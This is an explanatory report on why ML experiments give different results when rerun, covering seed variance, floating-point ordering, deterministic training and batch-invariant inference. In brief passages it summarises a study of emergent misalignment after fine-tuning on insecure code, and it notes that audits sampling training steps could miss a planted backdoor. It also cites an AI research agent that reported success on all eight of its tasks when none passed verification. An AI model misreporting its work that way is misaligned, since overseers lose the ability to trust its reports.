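# Seed variance and nondeterminism as limits on rerunning machine learning experiments

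## What it means to rerun a machine learning experiment

To rerun an experiment is to carry it out again and see whether the result is the same. This is the most direct check on a reported finding. It ought to be easy in machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from data, because the whole experiment is software, and a researcher who publishes the code, data and settings seems to have published all of it. Early computational scientists took a similar view. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, recalls that they treated computers as exact machines and paid little attention to experimental error. Jon Claerbout, the Stanford geophysicist who started the movement for reproducible computing in the early 1990s, wrote that "a clerk can do it" and that checking such work no longer took an expert.

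Two models trained with the same recipe usually differ a little in their weights and sometimes a good deal in what they do. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments in image classification and time series forecasting 100 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that controls the random choices. They argue that a model's performance is a distribution, not a single value. On this view, a published score and the score from a rerun are both draws from that distribution.

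### Where chance enters one experiment

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after a language model is fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow task. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on 5,400 examples of computer code, one copy on insecure code and the other, a control, on secure code. They then gave each copy 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and collected three completions of each, or 720 responses per copy. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every response from 0 to 10 for how well aligned it was. The result is the gap between the two copies' average scores, and a positive gap means that the copy trained on insecure code scored lower.

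Randomness enters before the first training step. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and new weights need starting values. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, some of which start at random values. The training program then feeds in the examples in batches, here 128 at a time over 43 steps, usually after shuffling them. The order matters because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used separate random sources for the starting weights and the data order, and trained with every combination of the two to see the effect of each. Other training recipes have more sources of randomness. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists random splits of the data, random alterations to training examples, and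 dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random during training.

Arithmetic is another, unintended source of variation between runs. A computer stores fractions to a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds a long list of numbers can change the last digits of the total. A GPU, the type of chip that does most machine learning, splits such sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order of addition can vary from run to run.

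The fine-tuned model then generates its responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top score. In a toy example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a customer-service system has four options with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The top option's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided among the options in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.50 selects the first option and a draw of 0.70 selects the second. Schreiber and Goldstein sampled at temperature 1. At temperature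 zero the program always takes the most probable token without a random draw, though hosted models can still give varying answers.

The last source of variation is the scorer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same responses again, 94% of its scores were identical, so it added little noise. It agreed only moderately with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That disagreement is not random in the same sense, because a rerun with a different judge changes how the responses are measured.

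The experimenter can control much of this randomness. The random draws come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the random seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same stream, so it fixes the initial weights, the data order and the sampling draws. It does not control the order of additions on a GPU or the behavior of a judge that runs on another company's servers. Seed variance is the variation in a result when the recipe stays the same and only the seed changes. Nondeterminism is the variation that remains between runs with identical code, data, settings and seed. In this report, a run is one complete execution of a training job, an evaluation or an AI agent's attempt at a task.

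### Reading the spread

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their experiment with two seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the first seed gave a gap of 0.99, which was not statistically significant, so it could plausibly have come from chance in the responses. The second gave a gap of 2.06, which was significant at the strictest level they used. A team that tried only one of these seeds would have reported either no clear effect or a strong one, depending on which it used.

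Those gaps are about 1.0 and 2.1. If three more seeds had given gaps of 1.4, 0.6 and 1.9 (invented for illustration), the mean of the five would be 1.4.

The standard deviation measures how far a single result typically falls from the mean. Take each result's distance from the mean, square it, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of results, and take the square root:

s = √[(0.4² + 0.7² + 0² + 0.8² + 0.5²) / 4] = √(1.54 / 4) ≈ 0.62

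The standard error measures how uncertain the mean is. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, here 0.62 / √5 ≈ 0.28. More runs shrink the standard error, and halving it takes four times as many. They do not shrink the standard deviation, which describes how much the recipe's results vary.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error by a method that captures the true mean 95% of the time. With five results, it extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, so here it runs from about 0.6 to 2.2. The gap is probably real, but its size is still quite uncertain. The multiplier depends heavily on the number of results. With only the two seeds that Schreiber and Goldstein ran, it is 12.7, and the interval runs from −5.4 to 8.5, which excludes almost nothing on a ten-point scale. A single result has no standard deviation,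 so it gives no interval. These multipliers also assume that results follow a bell curve, but Coakley and Gundersen found that they often do not, especially in time series forecasting.

The 720 responses do not solve this problem, because they measure precisely how one pair of trained models behaves. The significance test for each seed applies only to that seed's pair, so the two tests can disagree without either being wrong. Neither test is much help in predicting what a third seed would produce.

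### Three kinds of rerun

People use "rerun" for at least three different checks.

An exact repeat keeps everything the same, including the seed, the software and the hardware, and the output should match to the last bit. A match shows that the declared recipe produced the declared result, which rules out mistyped numbers and undisclosed training data. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) built a language model to allow this check. Anyone can replay a single step of its training on ordinary hardware and compare the outcome bit for bit with the published record. They distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same output every time on the same machine and software, and a bitwise reproducible one also gives the same output on different hardware. Most open models have neither the tools nor the records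 for such an audit, and following their published recipes faithfully produces slightly different weights. An exact repeat also can't show how much a result depends on the choice of seed. Replaying the second Llama seed exactly would return 2.06 every time, without revealing that another seed gives 0.99.

Rerunning an experiment several times with new seeds measures how much its result depends on chance. The researcher keeps the code, data and settings the same, changes the random draws, and checks how widely the results vary and whether the original falls well within their range. If a single rerun disagrees with the original, the researcher can't tell which of the two results was unusual. Every rerun also uses the same code, so it repeats any bugs in it.

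In an independent replication, someone writes new code, collects new data, or both. If the finding holds, it does not depend on one team's implementation. A failure is harder to interpret, since the cause may be a bug in the new code, a detail missing from the original paper, chance, or a finding that was never true. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, cite one long effort in which a researcher, working without the authors' code, reproduced the results of only 162 of 255 papers. They add that other studies attribute such shortfalls to missing code, missing data and thin descriptions of the experiments. How close a second result must be to count as a success is a separate, difficult question.

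Rerunning experiments is harder to discuss because fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report from the US National Academies, defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) used the reverse definitions for the badges it put on papers from 2016, then swapped them in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) to match other fields. Two computer science papers published a few years apart can therefore use the same word in opposite senses.

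The definitions below are close to those of the National Academies. Reproducing a result means getting it again from the original code and data, either bit for bit or, with new seeds, within the range of chance. Replicating it means getting it again with independent code or new data.

### Why AI agents make the question larger

For most of the field's history, people ran the experiments, and a reader who doubted a result could ask its author. That is changing with AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, writing code, running it, reading the output and choosing what to do next. Machine learning experiments suit this way of working. Salunkhe and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly have agents run experiments but still judge for themselves which results to trust.

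An agent's own account is a poor basis for that judgement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks when none passed verification. Rerunning the experiment is an obvious remedy because it does not depend on the agent's report. Another agent can do the work, but agents are not yet reliable at it. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to recover one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The best agent recovered 41% of the results where the authors had released code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it had to write the code. These rates also rest on a single attempt by each agent at each paper.

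Agents also add a source of randomness beyond those in the training recipe. *Infinity Machine* (2026) presents a research system and includes, with each result, a program that anyone can use to verify it. According to the paper, rerunning a session will produce different proposals, and the paper reports only one sequence of sessions per problem. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured both sources of randomness on one task, in which agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. Rerunning an agent's finished program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002. When the same agent repeated the task from the start under the same settings, the scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, about fifty times as large.

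### The argument under test

Put together, these facts suggest an argument about how much a rerun is worth. It has four premises.

1. Exact repeats are usually unavailable. Few experiments come with the seeds, software and hardware that a bit-for-bit match needs, and a hosted model can change between one day and the next.
2. Reruns that are not exact differ by chance, because the starting weights, the data order, the sampling and the arithmetic can all come out differently.
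3. These chance differences are often as large as the effects that papers report. The two Llama seeds differ by 1.07, more than the whole gap that the first one found. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared six pairings of an agent with a model, and the averages of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart, less than the standard deviation between identical runs of a typical pairing.
4. Enough runs to see past the chance differences often cost too much. For the differences between agents in that study, the usual formula calls for roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

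A single rerun would then be weak evidence, because either a match or a mismatch with the original result could be due to chance. This argument assumes that effects are usually small relative to the variation between runs and that experiments are often too expensive to repeat many times. It would not apply to an effect of many standard deviations or to an experiment that could easily be run a hundred times.

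## Why identical training runs can end with different weights

Two training runs with the same code, data, settings and seed can still finish with different weights. Much of this nondeterminism starts with rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. That order can change with the chip that does the work or how long part of a program waits for memory.

### How rounding makes order matter

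Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and rounds after every operation. Let a = 1.00, b = 0.004 and c = 0.004.

- (a + b) + c: 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 gives 1.004 again, which again rounds to 1.00.
- a + (b + c): 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008. Then 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

The exact answer is 1.008. The computer rounded correctly every time, but the small numbers were lost when it added them one by one to a large number, and kept when it added them to each other first. In ordinary arithmetic, the grouping does not change the sum, a property called associativity. Floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use for fractions, is not associative.

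FP32, a 32-bit format, holds about seven decimal digits. BF16, a 16-bit format that many training runs use to save time and memory, holds between two and three, so the toy computer is about as coarse as the format some models use to store their weights. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example in FP16, another 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which FP16 cannot represent and rounds back to −65,504, so adding 65,504 then gives 0.

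A rounding difference is usually tiny, but it carries over into every later training step. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) points out that models trained on different types of GPU can reach similar overall accuracy and still make very different predictions.

### What changes the order

Some of these changes happen between two runs on the same machine. In the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes how to change each weight, several GPU threads may need to add to the same place in memory. Some kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, use atomic adds, which stop threads from overwriting each other's additions but do not fix the order of those additions. That order depends on timing, which varies from run to run.

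Attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to the others, is a common example of an operation that can be nondeterministic. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the machine learning framework PyTorch, lists four versions of it. All four are deterministic in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, but three have nondeterministic backward passes by default. One of these three, flash attention, uses atomic operations.

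Timing can also affect which algorithm runs. cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations, can time several algorithms for convolution, an operation common in image models, and use the fastest for the rest of the run. The timings are noisy, so a later run on the same machine may use a different algorithm and add the numbers in a different order.

Other differences appear only when the hardware changes. Badash and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, add up their products. For each entry in a small block of the result, the circuit adds 16 products to a running total. Ampere chips, such as the A100, add the first eight products to the total, then the other eight. Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all 16 in one stage and keep one more binary digit during the addition. A small product can therefore affect the result on one chip but be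 lost on the other.

The same paper reports a sum with a true value of 0.002 that came out as 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S, a newer chip. This example is harder to explain because the two kinds of chip added in the same pattern in the paper's later tests.

Chips and compilers also differ in how they round individual operations. To compute a × b + c, a processor can use one fused instruction that rounds once, or multiply and then add, which rounds twice. On the three-digit computer, the fused instruction computes 1.23 × 1.01 + 0.003 as 1.2453 and rounds it to 1.25. The separate steps round the product to 1.24, add 0.003 to get 1.243, and round that to 1.24. Compilers choose between the two methods for speed, and their choice varies with the hardware.

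Division can also give different results on a CPU and an NVIDIA GPU. The CPU divides directly, while NVIDIA's software may multiply by a rounded reciprocal. With three digits of precision, 3 / 3 is 1.00 but 3 × 0.333 is 0.999. Processors also differ in how they handle subnormals, numbers so close to zero that the format stores them with reduced precision. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default.

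Runs can also differ for reasons other than rounding. CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs use different random number generators, so the same seed produces different numbers on each, and two runs can start training with different weights. Conventional data loaders, the programs that feed examples to the GPUs, also order the examples differently depending on the number of GPUs. Moving a run from 32 GPUs to 48 may therefore change the data order even if the seed stays the same.

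Finally, the cluster has to add together the gradients from all its GPUs. Each GPU computes its gradient, a list of proposed changes to the weights, from its own share of the batch. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, sets the order of addition according to the number of GPUs and the connections between them. Donaghy and colleagues, who built the replayable model Open-1B, found that adding the same gradients on one device gave a total within about one part in a hundred billion of NCCL's, but not bit-for-bit identical.

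### What a deterministic mode guarantees

PyTorch has a deterministic mode that removes many of these differences on a single machine. According to the reference page *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, the mode uses deterministic kernels where they exist and stops with an error where they don't. Some common operations have no deterministic version, including a running total of floating-point numbers on an NVIDIA GPU.

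Besides turning on the setting, the researcher must seed the separate random generators in Python, NumPy (a numerical library) and the data loader, and should turn off cuDNN's timing of algorithms. Some matrix operations stop with an error unless an environment variable is also set. If the researcher chooses the option to get warnings instead of errors, the fast attention kernels give one warning and then run their nondeterministic code, so a researcher who misses the warning may wrongly believe that the run is deterministic. NVIDIA's TAO training toolkit turns on deterministic controls by default and uses the warning option, but according to NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, it also forces the one deterministic version of attention.

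Even a correctly configured deterministic run may not match on another machine. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results between releases, between platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues trained with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the results still diverged. The runs were therefore not bitwise reproducible, though each may have been deterministic on its own GPU.

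### Making different machines agree

Srivastava and colleagues designed a method that lets a customer who pays a company to train a model check the work. It computes in FP64, a format with about twice as many digits as FP32, and rounds to FP32 after each operation, which removes most hardware differences. Some remain because two nearly identical results can fall on either side of a rounding boundary. On the three-digit computer, 1.0049 rounds to 1.00 and 1.0051 rounds to 1.01. The company therefore records which way it rounded when a result was close to a boundary, and the auditor copies those decisions. This gave exact repeats across the three GPU types for two models, the larger with 117 million weights.

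Later, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for these records by introducing RepOps, a library of kernels that add numbers in the same order on different GPUs. This can still be reasonably fast. In matrix multiplication, for example, each entry in the result is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute many entries at once, in any order, as long as the additions within each entry follow a fixed sequence.

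Verde's version of RepOps worked on one GPU at a time. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, the company that also developed Verde, extended it to training runs spread over several machines. Their fixes closely match the causes of nondeterminism.

| Source of difference | Fix in Open-1B |
|---|---|
| Order of additions in a kernel | One fixed order on all hardware |
| Fused or separate multiply-add | Always separate |
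| Subnormal numbers | Always replaced with zero |
| Division when averaging | Always multiplication by a precomputed reciprocal |
| Random number generators | Each number computed from the seed and its position |
| Data order | One sequence of text, set before the GPUs divide it |
| Sums across GPUs and machines | Fixed order within a machine, fixed pairing between machines |

Apple's GPUs discard subnormal numbers, so RepOps makes CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs discard them too. As a result, the CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs lose some of their normal precision. In general, the library adopts the behaviour of the least capable device.

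An ordinary random number generator keeps a running state, so a number can depend on how the GPU divided up the earlier draws. RepOps instead calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on which thread calculates it or how many others are running.

Similarly, the seed and the list of data files determine the data order, which is one long sequence of 4,097-token text windows. With 48 GPUs, each GPU loads every 48th window. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU loads a window, but each training step still uses the same windows.

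Donaghy and colleagues also trained the model using 8-bit whole numbers for most of its matrix multiplications. Adding whole numbers needs no rounding as long as the total fits in the available space, so the Tensor Cores can add them in any order without changing the result. Training this way was about 1.8 times as fast as with their reproducible BF16 version.

### Replaying a training step

Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Training took 80,957 steps and 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. They published the data, the code, a copy of the model saved every 100 steps, and a hash for every step. A hash is a short string calculated from a larger set of data, and in practice changing one bit of the data changes the hash.

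An auditor can repeat one step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU. For most of the run, each of the 48 GPUs processed six small batches per step. The auditor's device does the work of all 48 in turn:

1. It rebuilds the first GPU's six batches from the data sequence, computes their gradients and adds them up.
2. It does the same for the next GPU, adding the gradients of the eight GPUs in each machine in order and taking their average.
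3. It combines the averages from the six machines in the same pairs as the original cluster.
4. It updates the weights and compares the hash of the result with the published one.

The third step could take a lot of memory because each machine's average is as large as the model. To save memory, the audit program merges two averages as soon as their turn comes and writes the others to disk until then.

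The training run provided a partial test of the method. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each restart began from an earlier saved model and repeated some steps. The team validated each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. This shows the method working on the original cluster, but getting matching hashes on different kinds of hardware would be a harder test.

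At the speed per GPU that Donaghy and colleagues measured on one machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay all 400 billion tokens of the run. They propose instead that many auditors each check individual steps. At that speed, about 880 people with an H100 each could cover the run in a day, although consumer hardware would take longer. Checking only a sample of steps could miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), because someone can plant one with only a few training examples, and those could all fall in an unchecked step.

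### The price of bitwise reproducibility

Donaghy and colleagues measured the slowdown by running the same model design, recipe and data order in optimised PyTorch and in two versions of RepOps, all without calculating hashes. The table gives the speeds in tokens per second.

| Version | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
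| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |

On one machine, reproducible BF16 was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch, and the 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower. On six machines, the 8-bit version was about five times slower, which the paper gives as the overall slowdown. The gap narrowed partly because the cluster's slow network took up a larger share of PyTorch's shorter steps, so PyTorch gained less from the extra machines. A faster network would probably widen the gap again.

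Hashing added about six seconds to each step. With hashing on, as in the real run, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second; PyTorch was about 6.7 times as fast. An experimenter who needed exact repeats but no outside audit of individual steps could leave hashing off.

The 8-bit model also ended with a training loss, a measure of its prediction error, about 0.2 higher than that of a PyTorch BF16 version of the same recipe. Because of the overhead and a limited budget, Open-1B trained on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. It averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo.

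Verde's results were more encouraging. Training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100, and 374% longer on a smaller T4. But Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch in FP32 on one GPU. Large training runs normally use lower-precision formats and heavily optimised kernels, so the Open-1B figures are a better guide to the overhead of reproducibility at scale.

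Verde also offers a way to settle disagreements with less computation. A client gives the same training job to two companies. If their final hashes differ, a referee compares hashes from points along the two runs to find the first step where they differ, and then the first operation that differs within that step. The referee recomputes only that operation. If the companies save 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, each reruns less than 6% of the training. However, the client pays for the whole job twice, and the result is reliable only if at least one company is honest.

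Badash and colleagues try to avoid the slowdown during training. Hawkeye leaves the GPU's arithmetic unchanged and imitates it on a CPU, so they had to work out details that NVIDIA does not fully publish. In one test, they gave the Tensor Core two products that cancel, 1 and −1, and a third that they made smaller and smaller. The size at which the third product disappeared from the answer showed that an Ampere chip keeps 24 binary digits while adding FP16 products. Other tests revealed the order of the additions and the direction of rounding. The simulator they wrote from these findings matched the GPU to the last bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices.

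These tests also suggest that the circuits are not a source of randomness. Badash and colleagues found no sign that a Tensor Core reorders its sums from one run to the next, so its differences from another chip are fixed, and an auditor who knows which chip the trainer used can reproduce them. But Hawkeye is still far from replaying a training run exactly. It covers only matrix multiplication on three NVIDIA chip designs. It does not yet reproduce attention, convolutions or sums across machines, and its developers have not built it into a complete model.

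### When an exact repeat is possible

The claim that exact repeats are usually unavailable overstates the technical limits on repeating training runs. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that bit-exact reproducibility is a solvable engineering problem, and cites earlier work that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. Open-1B supports this view for a much larger distributed run.

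For a small experiment on one GPU, an exact repeat may need little more than deterministic settings, a record of the software versions and the same model of GPU. Repeating a large run exactly takes much more work, and the original team has to do most of it in advance. If they train a model with ordinary kernels on a large cluster, someone with different hardware cannot reproduce the run bit for bit afterwards, however careful they are. Hawkeye might eventually change this, but only if it is extended to cover the rest of a training step.

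Lack of access is the other barrier. Companies with closed models do not publish the weights or the full recipe, and many companies that release weights keep some or all of the training data private. An outsider who doesn't know what the model trained on can't repeat the run, whatever arithmetic library they use. Hatta also concedes that it is unrealistic to demand full reproducibility of a trillion-weight model from most organisations at 2026 prices. The premise is therefore right about most large models today, but because of price and secrecy, which could both change. Getting exactly the same answer again from a hosted model is a separate problem, because the server may process a request alongside a different number of others each time.

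Neither a complete audit nor an exact repeat of one Llama run would test the effect of the choice of seed. Open-1B used one global seed, 42, and only another training run could show whether seed 43 would have given a model with the same strengths and faults. Making a run exactly reproducible takes computing time that could go to such additional runs. At the measured slowdown, one reproducible run of this kind uses about as much computing time as five or six ordinary runs with different seeds.

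## Why the same prompt can get different answers at temperature zero

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though they make no random draws at that setting. This happens with hosted models and when researchers run models on their own machines with vLLM or SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models.

The common explanation is that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, corrected it.

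### How other people's requests change the sum

The company multiplied the same two random matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and all the results were bitwise identical. The GPU rounded its sums and ran many threads each time, so rounding and parallelism alone do not cause the variation. Atomic adds, which add numbers in whatever order the threads finish, can cause it, as they do in some backward passes during training, but the forward pass of a typical language model has none. In its kernels, either one GPU core sums a whole list, or several cores sum parts of it and combine the partial totals in a set order.

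A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers, but each user controls only one of those requests. The server processes many requests at once, in a batch, because that makes much better use of the GPU, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The GPU kernels use different methods for different batch sizes. These methods add the same numbers in different orders, so the totals can round differently.

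A computation is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference was the same on every repeat. The inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, so large products cancelled and made the rounding errors unusually visible. No information leaks from one user's request to another's. CPUs and TPUs, Google's AI chips, have the same problem.

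### Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention

Three operations in a language model add up long lists, and Thinking Machines Lab had to fix the order of addition in each.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the list, so the kernel has to add up the squares. With a large batch, the fast method is to give each core whole lists to add. With a small batch there are fewer lists than cores, so a fast kernel splits each list between several cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of the additions. The company's fix is to keep each list on a single core, whatever the batch size. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

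In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the result into rectangular tiles and gives each core a tile. A 1,024 by 1,024 result makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy the more than 100 cores of a modern data-centre GPU. The kernel may then split the sum for each entry between cores, a method called split-K. A small batch can also change which instruction the GPU's matrix circuits carry out. An instruction that handles 256 rows at a time wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so the library uses a smaller one, which may add the products in a different order. The fix is to use one tile size and one instruction for every batch.

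Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library in the lab's own tests. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss with the same kernels on an H100, using matrix shapes from Llama-3.1-8B. NVIDIA's library peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194, which is 63% slower. Thinking Machines Lab had not optimised its kernels, which do not use the split-K method or some features of newer chips.

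Attention is harder to make reproducible because it also sums over all the earlier tokens in the text. The server caches two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its key and its value. Some kernels add up the cached tokens separately from the new ones. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. It needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, five in all, but only four if the server processes all 128 tokens together. The order of addition therefore depends on how the server split the prompt. Thinking Machines Lab avoids this by putting the new keys and values into the cache before the addition starts, so their layout is always the same.

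Generating text one token at a time leaves the GPU little work to do in parallel, so attention kernels usually split the sum over earlier tokens as well. Depending on how many pieces it needs, a kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 or two of 500. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces and lets the number vary. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens always make three full pieces and one of 232.

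### From a rounding error to a different answer

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have split later into at least 72 different texts. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

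Gond and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a busy server, generating 512 tokens for each. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost nothing more in common, because the model generates each token from all the earlier ones.

A rounding error changes the answer only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities, which can shift even when the text stays the same. They ran four models on four types of chip, repeated each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The largest shifts were in probabilities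 between about 0.2 and 0.8.

The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, accounts for this. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first depends on the gap d between their scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A small change in the gap d changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If rounding moves the gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, while 0.99 becomes 0.991. Fu and colleagues found that rounding shifted the scores by similar amounts at every probability, and that four models of different makes and four sizes of one model varied about equally. A model that usually gives its next token a high probability, or that writes short answers, should therefore change its answers less often. They suggest that a researcher could estimate the risk of a changed answer from the probabilities in a single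 run.

### Reasoning models and numerical precision

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so their outputs have many more chances to diverge between runs. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary models at temperature zero. They ran each model in 12 setups, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

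| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points is between two and three problems. If two teams tested the first model in BF16, each in one of these setups, their scores would typically differ by about 13 points (the standard deviation times √2). On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. The lengths of its AIME answers varied far more than those of the ordinary models. The standard deviation for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens, against about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This variation is a problem for research on shorter reasoning, which reports length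 as a result.

In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers diverged. BF16's coarser rounding changes the top choice in such close cases much more often than FP32's does. In BF16, over 90% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers diverged between at least two of the 12 setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

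FP32 doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in BF16 and converts each to FP32 just before using it, which takes 34% less memory than running in FP32 throughout. Its answers diverged in fewer than 3.4% of cases. Batch-invariant kernels give exactly the same answer at any load, but only on the same type of GPU and the same software. Higher precision doesn't guarantee identical answers, but it makes answers agree most of the time even when the hardware differs.

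Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with smaller batches, but Fu and colleagues found that they varied more with larger ones. However, Yuan's team varied the number of GPUs at each batch size, while Fu's team used one GPU and varied the other prompts in the batch. Neither result shows that a researcher can avoid this variation by choosing a particular batch size.

### The price of getting the same answer

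Thinking Machines Lab timed its fix on one GPU by generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. The improved version therefore took about 62% longer than standard vLLM, and its throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, was about 38% lower. Some later papers confuse these figures. Hatta calls the 61.5% increase in running time a "throughput cost", and also says the test with 1,000 identical answers used Qwen3-8B, when the company ran it on the much larger 235B model.

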